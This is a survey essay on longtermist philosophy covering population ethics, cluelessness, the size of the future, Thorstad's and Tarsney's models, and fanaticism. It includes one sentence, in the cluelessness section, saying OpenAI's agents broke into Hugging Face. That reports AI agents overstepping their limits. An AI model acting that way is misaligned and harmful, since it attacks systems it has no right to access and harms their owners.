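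MacAskill accepts the repugnant conclusion, and he was one of 29 philosophers who signed a statement that implying it isn't a decisive reason to reject a theory. Alexander responded, "Just don't create new people!" If he had to adopt principles, he would say that creating miserable people is always bad and that creating people with positive but below-average lives is neutral or slightly bad. If those principles also led to a terrible conclusion, he would refuse to apply them to extreme cases and would stay in the original world. His near-term reasons for working against existential risk don't depend on any of this.

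Stopping here is consistent, but it requires him to admit that a series of apparent improvements can end in something he rejects. It is also compatible with the modest thesis. Alexander notes that population ethics takes up one chapter of MacAskill's book and doesn't really affect its conclusion.

### Why rejecting the total view may change little

Alexander's rule refers to average happiness, so applying it requires deciding whom to include in the average. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that this choice matters a great deal. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better, and an additive axiology treats the value of a world as the sum of the values of the lives in it. The total view is additive, unlike the average view.

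In their example, ten billion people each have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or add new people at 1.5. On the total view, adding people is better if we add at least about 7 billion. On the average view, adding people is never better, because the average would stay below 1.5, while raising everyone's welfare would bring it to 2.

Now suppose that another 990 billion beings exist, also at 1, and that our choice doesn't affect them. Raising our ten billion to 2 now lifts the overall average only to 1.01, and adding 21 billion people at 1.5 lifts it slightly further. In general, if *N* beings already exist with average welfare *a*, adding *n* people with welfare *w* changes the average by

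*n*(*w* − *a*) / (*N* + *n*).

When *N* is much larger than *n*, this is almost exactly *n*(*w* − *a*) / *N*. Dividing every option's value by the same *N* doesn't change which option is best, so someone who maximises the average ends up adding the amounts by which new lives exceed *a*. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view and several related ones converge in this way on a critical-level view. Various egalitarian theories converge on prioritarianism, an additive view that gives extra weight to the worst off.

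They think the real background population is large, since it includes everyone who has ever lived, the quintillions of animals on Earth at any one time, and perhaps distant aliens. Rejecting additive theories may therefore do little to reduce the importance of a large future.

Unlike the total view, the average view still limits how much good adding people can do. In the example, no number of people at welfare level 1.5 can raise the average by more than half a point, so adding them can never be more than 50 times as good as helping the present ten billion. A larger human future even makes things worse on the average view if the background beings live better than our descendants would. The theorems don't apply to person-affecting views, which depend on who exists and not just on how many people have each level of welfare.

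### Cluelessness

Greaves's example of the old lady also creates a problem for the claim that we can predictably do good. Pausing to help her across the road changes who is born, and so changes everything those people and their descendants do. The number of changed lives grows with each generation, so the effects don't fade, and they don't reliably cancel out. If each of 10,000 independent effects is randomly worth plus or minus one, their sum will typically be about 100 above or below zero, far more than the value of helping her. So we can never be much more than 50 percent confident that doing so will turn out for the best.

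Greaves thinks this kind of cluelessness is harmless. Helping might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but not helping is just as likely to, so the possibilities cancel in expectation even though the actual effects don't. This argument relies on a principle of indifference, by which we give possibilities equal credence when our evidence doesn't favour any of them. The philosopher James Lenman rejects the principle because it can produce contradictions. Suppose all we know is that someone will take a book from a shelf. The probability that it is red is one half if we treat red and not red as equally likely, but one in however many colours there are if we treat each colour as equally likely. Greaves replies that indifference is much less problematic than Lenman supposes.

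Greaves takes other cases more seriously. A charity that saves children also affects population growth, incomes and politics. There are reasons to think these changes help later generations and different reasons to think they harm them, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. She calls this complex cluelessness.

Some philosophers respond with imprecise credences, in which a person has a range of probabilities instead of one and prefers an action only if it is better on every probability in the range. Suppose an AI policy will either lower extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 or, if it backfires, raise it by the same amount. If the chance of success could reasonably be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent, the expected effect ranges from raising the risk by 2 in a million to lowering it by 4 in a million. On this view, the policy is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly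 as good as doing nothing.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has developed the most thorough recent version of the objection, thinks our situation is worse than this. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni argues that we have not thought of many of the outcomes that matter, and understand the rest too coarsely to judge how good or bad they would be. For example, someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might speed up superintelligence to protect humanity from other dangers. Work on controlling AI could make companies complacent or help them build stronger systems faster. DiGiovanni concludes that concern for everyone, everywhere and at all times, gives us no reason to prefer one such strategy to another. Honesty, compassion and loyalty to people close to us can still guide what we do.

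Greaves and MacAskill reply that no plausible degree of imprecision undermines strong longtermism. They treat unawareness as ordinary uncertainty, which we can handle by estimating expected value. If we don't yet know which projects help, we can pay for research or save the money until we do. DiGiovanni answers that those strategies also have effects we haven't thought of, and that a single best guess about those effects is arbitrary.

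Thornley won an August 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, which attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). Thornley's essay shows that some options can be ruled out even when probabilities are imprecise. Suppose one policy is worth 10 on one probability estimate and 0 on another, a second policy is worth 0 and 10, and a third is worth 4 on both. Neither of the first two beats the third on both estimates, but tossing a coin to choose between them is worth 5 on both, so nobody should choose the third. One judge objected that the remaining options can still look excellent on one estimate and terrible on another. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company, instead of leaving to campaign for a pause, might be such an option. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds.

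The argument is most convincing against confidence in particular projects. In 2021, Greaves and colleagues gave OpenAI as an example of an organisation working to align AI with the right values, and five years later its agents broke into Hugging Face. That doesn't show that supporting OpenAI's safety work was a mistake, but it shows how hard it is to know whether it was. It is less clear that we are equally ignorant about whether preventing everyone's death would be good.

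Near-termist donors can't simply cite cluelessness as an objection to longtermism, because a malaria charity also has unknown effects on the distant future. They often prefer such charities because they can see whether the work succeeds. Observed results are a good reason to believe that the work saves children, but they don't establish that its total consequences are good. Greaves responds by choosing projects mainly for their expected long-run effects.

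Another response, called bracketing, is to set aside the people for whom we can't tell whether an action is better or worse, and act for the sake of the rest. This fits how many donors think about a child who needs a malaria net. DiGiovanni doubts that bracketing will settle the matter, because the same donation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we don't know how those effects balance.

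## What must be true for the size of the future to outweigh everything else?

Someone can care a great deal about future generations and still conclude that present needs should usually come first. In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad says an option swamps short-term concerns when its expected long-term benefits are larger than the expected short-term effects of anything else we could do. A donor with such an option can all but ignore effects in the next hundred years. Whether any real option is like this depends on how many people could live in the future and how long the effects of present actions will last.

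### Bostrom's figures

Most of the energy that stars give off goes unused. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, treats this as a loss, because an advanced civilisation could use that energy to support happy lives. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If ordinary humans settled it and ten billion of them lived around each star, it would hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. More than ten trillion potential lives would then be lost for each second of delay in settling it.

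A second estimate replaces human bodies with simulated minds. Computers built around a star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>, so the computers around one star could run 10<sup>25</sup> minds. On this estimate, each second of delay means about 10<sup>29</sup> fewer lives. The extra factor of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> depends on whether our descendants can build such computers and whether simulated minds have experiences that matter as much as ours.

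Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety before speed, even though these numbers seem to favor hurrying. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of it, so avoiding that delay is worth about as much as lowering the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point. No policy we might adopt would delay space settlement by that long. In a 2025 *Summary thread* on *Essays on Longtermism*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the value of simply bringing progress forward does not grow with the length of humanity's future, so it can rarely match the value of reducing existential risk.

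Bostrom thinks that if only existing people count, and none of them will live to benefit from space settlement, preventing extinction is very important but not dominant, in the same range as fighting poverty, hunger and disease. The argument that the size of the future outweighs everything else therefore depends on counting people who would otherwise never exist.

In 2013 Bostrom gave a much smaller estimate, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. He inferred that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

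### The argument for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill's argument, which became the second chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, doesn't depend on one picture of the future. In the 2021 text of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they use six scenarios from Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*

| Where people live | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds |
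|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Solar System | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Milky Way | 10<sup>36</sup> | 10<sup>45</sup> |

The Earth row assumes that humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, and the Milky Way row assumes ten trillion years. The largest numbers are so much larger than the rest that they dominate any average. Even a 0.01 percent credence that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10<sup>32</sup> lives to the expected total. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of that total is at least 10<sup>24</sup> lives, but they also test their argument with lower estimates of 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup>.

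"The Case for Strong Longtermism" estimates the value of spending $1 billion on AI safety. It gives at least a 0.1 percent chance to an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and assumes that the money would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. The spending would then reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000. With 10<sup>24</sup> expected future lives, that is worth 10<sup>19</sup> lives.

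| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Compared with a health charity at $4,000 per life |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (alive now) | 80,000 | About a third as many |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 1 billion | 4,000 times as many |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 10 trillion | 40 million times as many |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> | 40 trillion times as many |

If the expected number of future lives is 10<sup>14</sup>, only spending on AI safety clearly beats malaria nets, which save 0.025 lives per $100. The same amount saves 0.02 lives if spent on preparing for pandemics and 0.00003 if spent on looking for the remaining large asteroids. So a reader who rules out space settlement and digital minds has to rely on the AI estimate, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence supports it.

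From these comparisons they argue for axiological strong longtermism. According to this thesis about value, in the most important decisions we face, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. These decisions include how a society or donor spends money when free to choose any cause, and which career a person chooses. The thesis would hold if the far-future benefits we can achieve without net harm to the near future are many times greater than the best near-term benefits.

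Deontic strong longtermism adds that we ought to choose such options. Greaves and MacAskill infer this duty from the options' value, using the same reasoning as in the case of the drowning child, where the high stakes outweigh a minor personal sacrifice.

This step fails on moral theories that do not allow tiny benefits to many different people to be added together. An AI safety grant gives each future person only a minute chance of a better life, so on these theories even 10<sup>19</sup> expected lives may create no duty to fund it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could also expect to make only a tiny difference to any other individual, yet may have had a duty to fight. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because the soldier was not giving up a chance to save many identified people. Karri Heikkinen advises longtermists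 to argue against such theories instead of trying to accommodate them.

The argument also works only if future welfare counts as much as present welfare. If we valued welfare 1 percent less for each year of delay, the whole future would count for about as much as a hundred years at today's level of welfare. Greaves and MacAskill say their case would fail with even a modest discount of this kind, though almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting.

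### The danger has to pass

A large future is worth protecting only to the extent that humanity would otherwise live to enjoy it. Suppose that the risk of extinction is the same in every century, and call it *r*. The chance of surviving *k* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Adding these chances together gives the expected number of centuries that humanity completes, starting with this one:

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = (1 − *r*) / *r*.

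If the risk is *r* in every century, humanity can expect to complete (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries, which is about 1/*r* when *r* is small. At a risk of 20 percent, that is four centuries. With ten billion lives per century, the total is 40 billion lives, not 100 trillion.

Suppose that $1 billion lowers this century's risk by 1 in 100,000 and leaves later risks unchanged. If the money saves humanity this century, humanity gains this century and an average of (1 − *r*) / *r* more, or 1/*r* in total. If *r* is 20 percent, that is five centuries, or 50 billion lives. A 1 in 100,000 chance of gaining them is worth 500,000 lives, at a cost of $2,000 each. AI safety is then twice as cost-effective as the health charity, compared with 4,000 times under the 10<sup>14</sup> estimate.

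If later centuries are just as dangerous as this one, removing all of this century's risk adds *r* × 1/*r*, or exactly one century, to the expected future, whether the risk was 1 percent or 50 percent. That is ten billion lives, which is an enormous benefit but not an astronomical one, since it is comparable to the present population. On that assumption, a higher estimate of existential risk doesn't strengthen the case that the size of the future outweighs everything else.

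The case for swamping is much stronger if existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Longtermists call this hypothesis the "time of perils", a phrase Tarsney traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table shows what the same $1 billion achieves at different levels of later risk.

| Risk in each later century | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Compared with the health charity |
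|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 500,000 | Twice as many |
| 1 percent | 10 million | 40 times as many |
| 0.1 percent | 100 million | 400 times as many |
| 1 in a million | 100 billion | 400,000 times as many |

The risk also has to fall soon. If it stays at 20 percent per century, humanity has only an 11 percent chance of getting through the next ten centuries and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of getting through the next fifty.

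There are reasons to expect extinction risk to fall. Once people live in many star systems, no local disaster can kill everyone. Advanced AI might also make a civilisation unusually stable. Greaves and MacAskill treat permanent rule by an AI as a danger, but a system with good values might use the same power to prevent catastrophes. People who expect AI to be that powerful therefore have more reason than most to believe in a time of perils.

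Tarsney finds the hypothesis plausible but "highly speculative". Space settlement clearly protects against asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change, but it may offer little protection against hostile superintelligence or engineered diseases. People a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined most of the dangers that worry us now, and future technology may bring others.

### Thorstad's corrections

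Several influential calculations leave out later dangers or treat them as easy to remove. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) begins with Bostrom's claim about the value of reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point. That figure refers to the total risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, humanity must keep the risk below about 2 in a million in each century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent, so this seemingly tiny reduction may require making every century about 100,000 times safer, although we have little control over most of them.

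This objection is weaker if we live in a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which risks will be tiny whatever we do. The present generation then only has to get humanity through that period, and a small reduction in this century's risk reduces the total risk by about as much. In that case Bostrom's arithmetic is roughly right, but it depends on a forecast that he did not state in the calculation.

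Thorstad's second correction concerns background risk, the danger from everything a project doesn't address. Preventing extinction by a pandemic is worth less if a war or an AI system is likely to cause extinction soon afterwards. Thorstad tests this on a biosecurity study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which spending $250 billion cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent. In one of the study's three models, that spending buys a year of life for $18 to $50, compared with about $100 for a good health charity. If the total existential risk is 20 percent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises again, to between $35,000 and $100,000.

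The result depends on how dangerous the century is and how much of the danger is biological. With a total risk of 1 percent per century, the same model gives a cost of $1,800 to $5,000 per year of life, still far more than the charity's. But in the model with the highest biological risk, the cost is $13 to $50, and biosecurity is more cost-effective than the charity even without a time of perils. The correction removes the astronomical margin, but it doesn't show that near-term projects are always better.

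Thorstad's third correction is to the number of future people. Estimates such as 10<sup>14</sup> assume the population stays near the number the Earth could support. Demographers expect it to peak this century at no more than about 12 billion and then fall, because birth rates are dropping below the level needed to replace each generation. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. With 30 billion lives at stake, the $1 billion AI programme saves 300,000, about as many as the health charity.

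Smaller disasters may also matter more than longtermists usually assume. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) argues that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. If the population doesn't grow back to a fixed ceiling, a war or famine also prevents the births of the descendants its victims would have had. Thorstad says such shocks could reduce the number of future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. A charity that saves children's lives may therefore have a larger long-term effect than the usual comparison with extinction risk reduction suggests.

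Low birth rates might not last, however. Groups with many children could make up a growing share of the population, or technology could make raising children much easier. Thorstad doubts both, because birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups where they are highest, and washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline. This is reasonable evidence about the next century or two, but much weaker evidence about people living in a thousand years. It may not apply at all to digital minds, which Thorstad leaves out of this part of the analysis.

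A more general reply is that we should average over what we don't know. Greaves and MacAskill point out that even a 50 percent chance of no future people only halves the expected number, whereas a 1 percent chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years multiplies their lowest estimate by 100. The same reasoning applies to the time of perils. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident that the risk will stay at 20 percent per century, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it will fall to 1 in a million after this century. The $1 billion would then save about a billion lives in expectation, 4,000 times as many as the health charity would save.

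This is the best reply to Thorstad's point about background risk, because 99 percent confidence is already very high for a forecast about the next million centuries. But nearly all of the expected benefit then comes from a scenario the person thinks is almost certainly false. The reply also fails if the credence is small enough, because at one in a million, the time of perils adds only 100,000 lives to the original 500,000. The possibility that we live in a simulation, which would probably make the future smaller, could lower the estimate further.

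### Tarsney's model of lasting effects

A replacement for humanity could cancel the benefit of surviving this century, just as a later extinction could. Our survival makes less difference if, without us, another intelligent species would evolve on Earth or aliens would later settle our part of the universe. Tarsney groups such replacements with later catastrophes and asks how rare all these events must be for longtermism to hold.

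The model compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes provide 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. To estimate the increase, Tarsney supposes that if all of humanity worked only on this for those thousand years, they could raise the chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. Tarsney considers this estimate almost certainly far too pessimistic and uses it to make the test hard for longtermism.

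If humanity stays on Earth, it produces about 6 billion years of healthy life each year, and the benefit lasts about 1/*r* years, where *r* is now the yearly rate of cancelling events. Longtermism wins if

2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> × 6 billion / *r* > 10,000,

which requires *r* to be below about 0.000000012 per year, or roughly 1 in 800,000 per century. This is an extremely demanding condition for a species living on one planet.

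In the other version, people begin to settle space in a thousand years and spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people living around the average star. The number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, so a longer future contains many more people. Longtermism then holds if *r* is below 0.000135 per year, about 1.3 percent per century. Thorstad replies that settlers would probably build up each new colony before moving on. If they take a thousand years at each stop and the next star is five light years away, they advance at 1/200 of the speed of light, and the threshold drops to about 0.15 percent per century.

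The assumed effect of the money matters as much as the rate of later disasters. At Tarsney's rate, $1 billion lowers the risk by 2 in 100 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 1 in 100,000 is 500,000 times larger. If Tarsney's $1 million lowered the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and civilisation within the Solar System eventually produced 100 times as much welfare as today's, the Earth-bound version would favour longtermism even if the risk of later disasters were 0.6 percent per year, or about 45 percent per century.

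Tarsney then averages over several possibilities. Suppose we give a 1 in 1,000 credence to space settlement and, if it happens, a 1 in 1,000 credence to cancelling events happening only once in a million years. The longtermist option is then at least 47 times as good as the health programmes, even with the pessimistic figure for what the money achieves. Adding a one in a million credence that settlers will build computers full of happy minds around each star raises this to about 160 billion times.

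Longtermism therefore does well in the model if we maximise expected value. But Tarsney warns that its advantage could depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10<sup>−18</sup> or less. One of the paper's referees suggested that the probability of the star-sized computers and very fast space travel might be as low as 10<sup>−1000</sup>, which would make their contribution negligible. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that relying on small probabilities doesn't undermine their case, but they list it among the case's weakest points.

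### Longtermists who stop before swamping

Thorstad's argument about scope allows for some swamping options. Starting in the 1990s, the Space Guard Survey tracked about 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, for $70 million. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that the survey was a swamping option, meaning that its expected long-term benefits were greater than any short-term benefit the US Congress could have bought with the money. A large asteroid impact is an unusual danger because scientists can estimate how often one happens and because extinction would be permanent.

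Thorstad argues that the size of the future does not outweigh everything else in most decisions, because the probability of a long-term effect often falls faster than the size of the effect grows. Suppose the possible long-term effects of an action follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equivalent to ten lives saved. The chance of doing more good than saving 50 lives is then below one in a million, and effects on trillions of people are so improbable that they add almost nothing to the expected value. Thorstad also cites research on how long historical changes last as evidence that most actions have no large, lasting effects. Possible good and bad effects may also cancel out, and we may not know about the options that would help the distant future most.

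The effects of a real action might not follow a bell curve, and the result depends on which curve we assume. If the probability of an effect falls only slowly as its size increases, large effects can still dominate. Thorstad's argument is therefore best used to challenge longtermists to show, for each kind of decision, why its effects would last.

Greaves and MacAskill can accept much of Thorstad's argument, since they claim only that the far future dominates our most important decisions. The argument is a bigger problem for those who extend longtermism further. Thorstad cites the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who suggested that even the choice of a topic for dinner-table conversation should serve goals that track the value of the far future.

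Political philosophers can also use longtermism without letting the size of the future outweigh everything else. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023) discusses the view that we should give significant weight to very long-term effects when we judge institutions. A government that accepted this view could require an assessment of long-term risks before approving a powerful new technology and still spend most of its budget on the needs of its present citizens.

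For a donor, these positions differ mainly in how much better AI safety looks than the alternatives. Someone who expects the risk to stay at 20 percent per century can still calculate that AI safety does twice as much good as a health charity. But the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the donor can reasonably choose by the quality of the evidence, or divide the money. If AI safety instead comes out 40 trillion times better, its estimate could be a billion times too high and it would still be 40,000 times better.

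## Why would anyone accept a gamble on a tiny probability of vast value?

If 10<sup>24</sup> future lives are at stake, AI safety work could reduce the risk 40 trillion times less than Greaves and MacAskill assume and still do as much good as the health charity. To match the 250,000 people whom the charity would save with $1 billion, the AI spending has to cut the risk of extinction by only 2.5 in 10<sup>19</sup>, because

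2.5 × 10<sup>−19</sup> × 10<sup>24</sup> = 250,000.

That is about the chance of guessing, on the first try, one particular second from a period nine times as long as the age of the universe. If a project's odds of success were slightly better than that, a donor who followed the calculation would fund it and let 250,000 people die, even though the project would almost certainly achieve nothing.

This step assumes that expected value remains the right guide, that there is no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be, and that no probability is too small to count. Everyone accepts a mild version of this. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell describes Kayla, who has a cough that is very likely an allergy but might be COVID-19. She misses her mother's birthday party to avoid endangering her grandfather, which is sensible even though her sacrifice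 is probably pointless. People disagree about how far such reasoning can go.

Philosophers call the extreme version fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the view that, for any finite good we could have for certain and any probability above zero, there is some finite good so large that a chance of it at that probability is better. For example, if the sure good is a billion lives and the probability is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, an expected-value maximiser would take the gamble for a prize of more than 10<sup>109</sup> lives. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory article, the sure good is a utopia, which a fanatic would give up for a minute chance of a sufficiently better one.

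Someone who is moderately cautious about risk would still accept the gamble if the prize were large enough. Suppose a person maximises the expected square root of the number of lives saved, so that saving four people counts only twice as much as saving one. They would rather save one life for sure than take a 40 percent chance of saving four, but they would still give up the billion lives if the prize exceeded 10<sup>209</sup> lives. To reject fanaticism, a person needs either a ceiling on how much outcomes can count or a rule for disregarding small probabilities.

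### The mugger and the physicist

Nick Bostrom gave the problem its best-known form in a 2009 dialogue, "Pascal's Mugging". An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow and use magic to give you an enormous number of happy days. You think there is one chance in a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) that he can do it. If he promises 10<sup>18</sup> days, handing over your wallet gains you 1,000 happy days in expectation, which are worth far more than the wallet. If you lower your estimate, he can promise more days to make up for it. Bostrom's own figures for the size of the future did much to create this problem, and he told the story to show that such reasoning leads to absurdity.

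You might reply that larger promises are less believable. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. You might also reply that a magician is just as likely to reward people who keep their wallets. These are good reasons to refuse this stranger, but they depend on what you believe about him. They don't guarantee that probabilities will always fall fast enough or that opposite possibilities will always cancel exactly. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) says it would be "suspiciously convenient" if they did.

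Wilkinson's example, Dyson's Wager, has no dishonest stranger. Suppose you have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first will spend it on bednets and will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that life could use it to go on thinking forever if the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't. There is a tiny chance that your donation, and only your donation, leads to infinitely many blissful lives. Infinite value raises its own difficulties, but the argument needs only a large enough finite value. In Barrett's finite version, one charity saves 1,000 lives for certain and the other has a 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> chance of producing 10<sup>27</sup> lives. The second option is worth a billion lives in expectation, a million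 times as many as the first.

Wilkinson accepts the gamble. He admits that it feels wrong but thinks we should distrust the feeling, because our intuitions about probability are unreliable. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. Jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. Barrett agrees that first impressions about probability are unreliable but finds that the objection to fanaticism grows stronger on reflection. This distinction seems fair, since most people will correct the insurance mistake once it is explained, whereas many philosophers who understand expected value still reject Dyson's Wager.

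The usual practical defence of expected value, that someone who maximises it will almost certainly come out ahead over many bets, also gives little support to gambles on tiny probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we live only once and don't have time for enough bets. Wilkinson replies that the fate of the world depends on a great many people's choices, so long shots will eventually succeed if everyone takes them. But if each of 8 billion people took a different gamble with a 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> chance of success, the chance that any of them succeeded would be about 1 in 125 million. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, which would solve the problem but is a further speculation.

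### Thousands of good trades

A better argument for fanaticism starts from trades that almost anyone would make. Suppose you can save one life for certain, and someone offers you a 99 percent chance of saving ten instead. That looks like an improvement. Each later offer again multiplies the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99.

| Trades accepted | Chance of saving anyone | Lives saved if it works |
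|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 1 |
| 1 | 99 percent | 10 |
| 10 | 90 percent | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| 100 | 37 percent | 10<sup>100</sup> |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> |
| 4,124 | Less than 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>4,124</sup> |

If each option is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first. Philosophers call this a continuum argument. It assumes only that a large enough gain can always make up for a slight loss of probability, not that expected value is the right guide.

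*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a series of trades with the devil. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life, and he offers to swap it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. You accept, and you keep accepting further trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After an hour and 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and you die that night.

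Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to compare uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features:

- **Recklessness**, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. For any sure good, an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough good is better.
- **Timidity.** At some point a slight fall in probability matters so much that no increase in the prize can make up for it.
- **Intransitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

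If your preferences are intransitive, you can accept every trade and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first. But if you prefer each new ticket to the old one, and the original to the last, you would pay a small fee for every trade and another to get your first ticket back, leaving you with the ticket you started with and less money. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity. They find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of goods, and they describe the problems with each without choosing between them. Beckstead had taken a firmer position in the 2013 thesis that helped found strong longtermism. According to Wilkinson, Beckstead treated even a weak form of fanaticism there as a reason to reject a moral theory.

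One of their arguments makes timidity look worse. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might say that this is no worse than a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number of people, however large. Now suppose the raffle changes so that a win saves 10,000 people 99 percent of the time and 999 people the rest of the time. That is surely better, since a win nearly always saves ten times as many people and otherwise saves only one fewer. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> lives and otherwise saves nobody. The timid person has to reject one of these apparent improvements, or deny that a series of improvements leaves the raffle better than it was.

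Barrett is willing to be timid only about negligible probabilities, and thinks the boundary of the negligible is vague. If you take sand from a heap one grain at a time, no single grain seems to decide whether it is still a heap, but the heap eventually disappears. Similarly, no single trade seems to turn a serious chance into a negligible one. This fits what most people would say about the table. They would say that a 37 percent chance of saving 10<sup>100</sup> people is clearly better than saving one, that a chance below 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> is clearly not, and that there is no obvious place to stop in between.

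This explains why we can't find the bad trade, and it makes the argument much weaker. But it doesn't settle what a donor should do in borderline cases, where the choice between two projects could depend on whether a probability of 1 in a million counts as negligible.

### Why ancient Egypt might matter

The average view in population ethics judges outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Philosophers have long objected that this makes the welfare of ancient Egyptians relevant to whether we should have children. Wilkinson argues that everyone who rejects fanaticism faces a similar problem.

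The argument relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. A ticket with a 20 percent chance of $100 dominates one with a 10 percent chance of $100, and few decision theorists would dispute that it is better.

Barrett's simplified example has five equally likely states of the world. The long shot has a 1 in 5 chance of success, which keeps the table small but means the person choosing must be cautious enough to prefer saving one life for certain to a 20 percent chance of saving 1,000. The third row shows how many good lives there were in the distant past, a number this person doesn't know and can't change.

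| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Past lives | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long shot plus past | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing plus past | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The last two rows both give equal chances of a total of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and differ only in the remaining possibility, which is 1,000 with the long shot and 5 with the sure thing. The long shot therefore dominates, and someone who cares about the total has to choose it. Uncertainty about people who died thousands of years ago reversed the choice. The same construction works for a chance of 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> if the value of the past has 10<sup>18</sup> equally likely possibilities.

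In this example, the state of the world determines both the past and the result of the gamble. Wilkinson shows that the reversal can also happen when the two are unconnected, as long as the value of the past is uncertain enough. This creates a second embarrassment, which Wilkinson names after Indology, the study of India's history. Suppose you are uncertain how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. You now have to prefer the long shot. But if you spent years on research and learned exactly how good life was there, you would prefer the sure thing, whatever you had found. It seems irrational to keep choosing the long shot when you know that any discovery would change your mind.

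Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is less absurd than the alternatives, and adds that if we have to accept it, we may as well accept expected value theory too.

### The fanatic's own paradoxes

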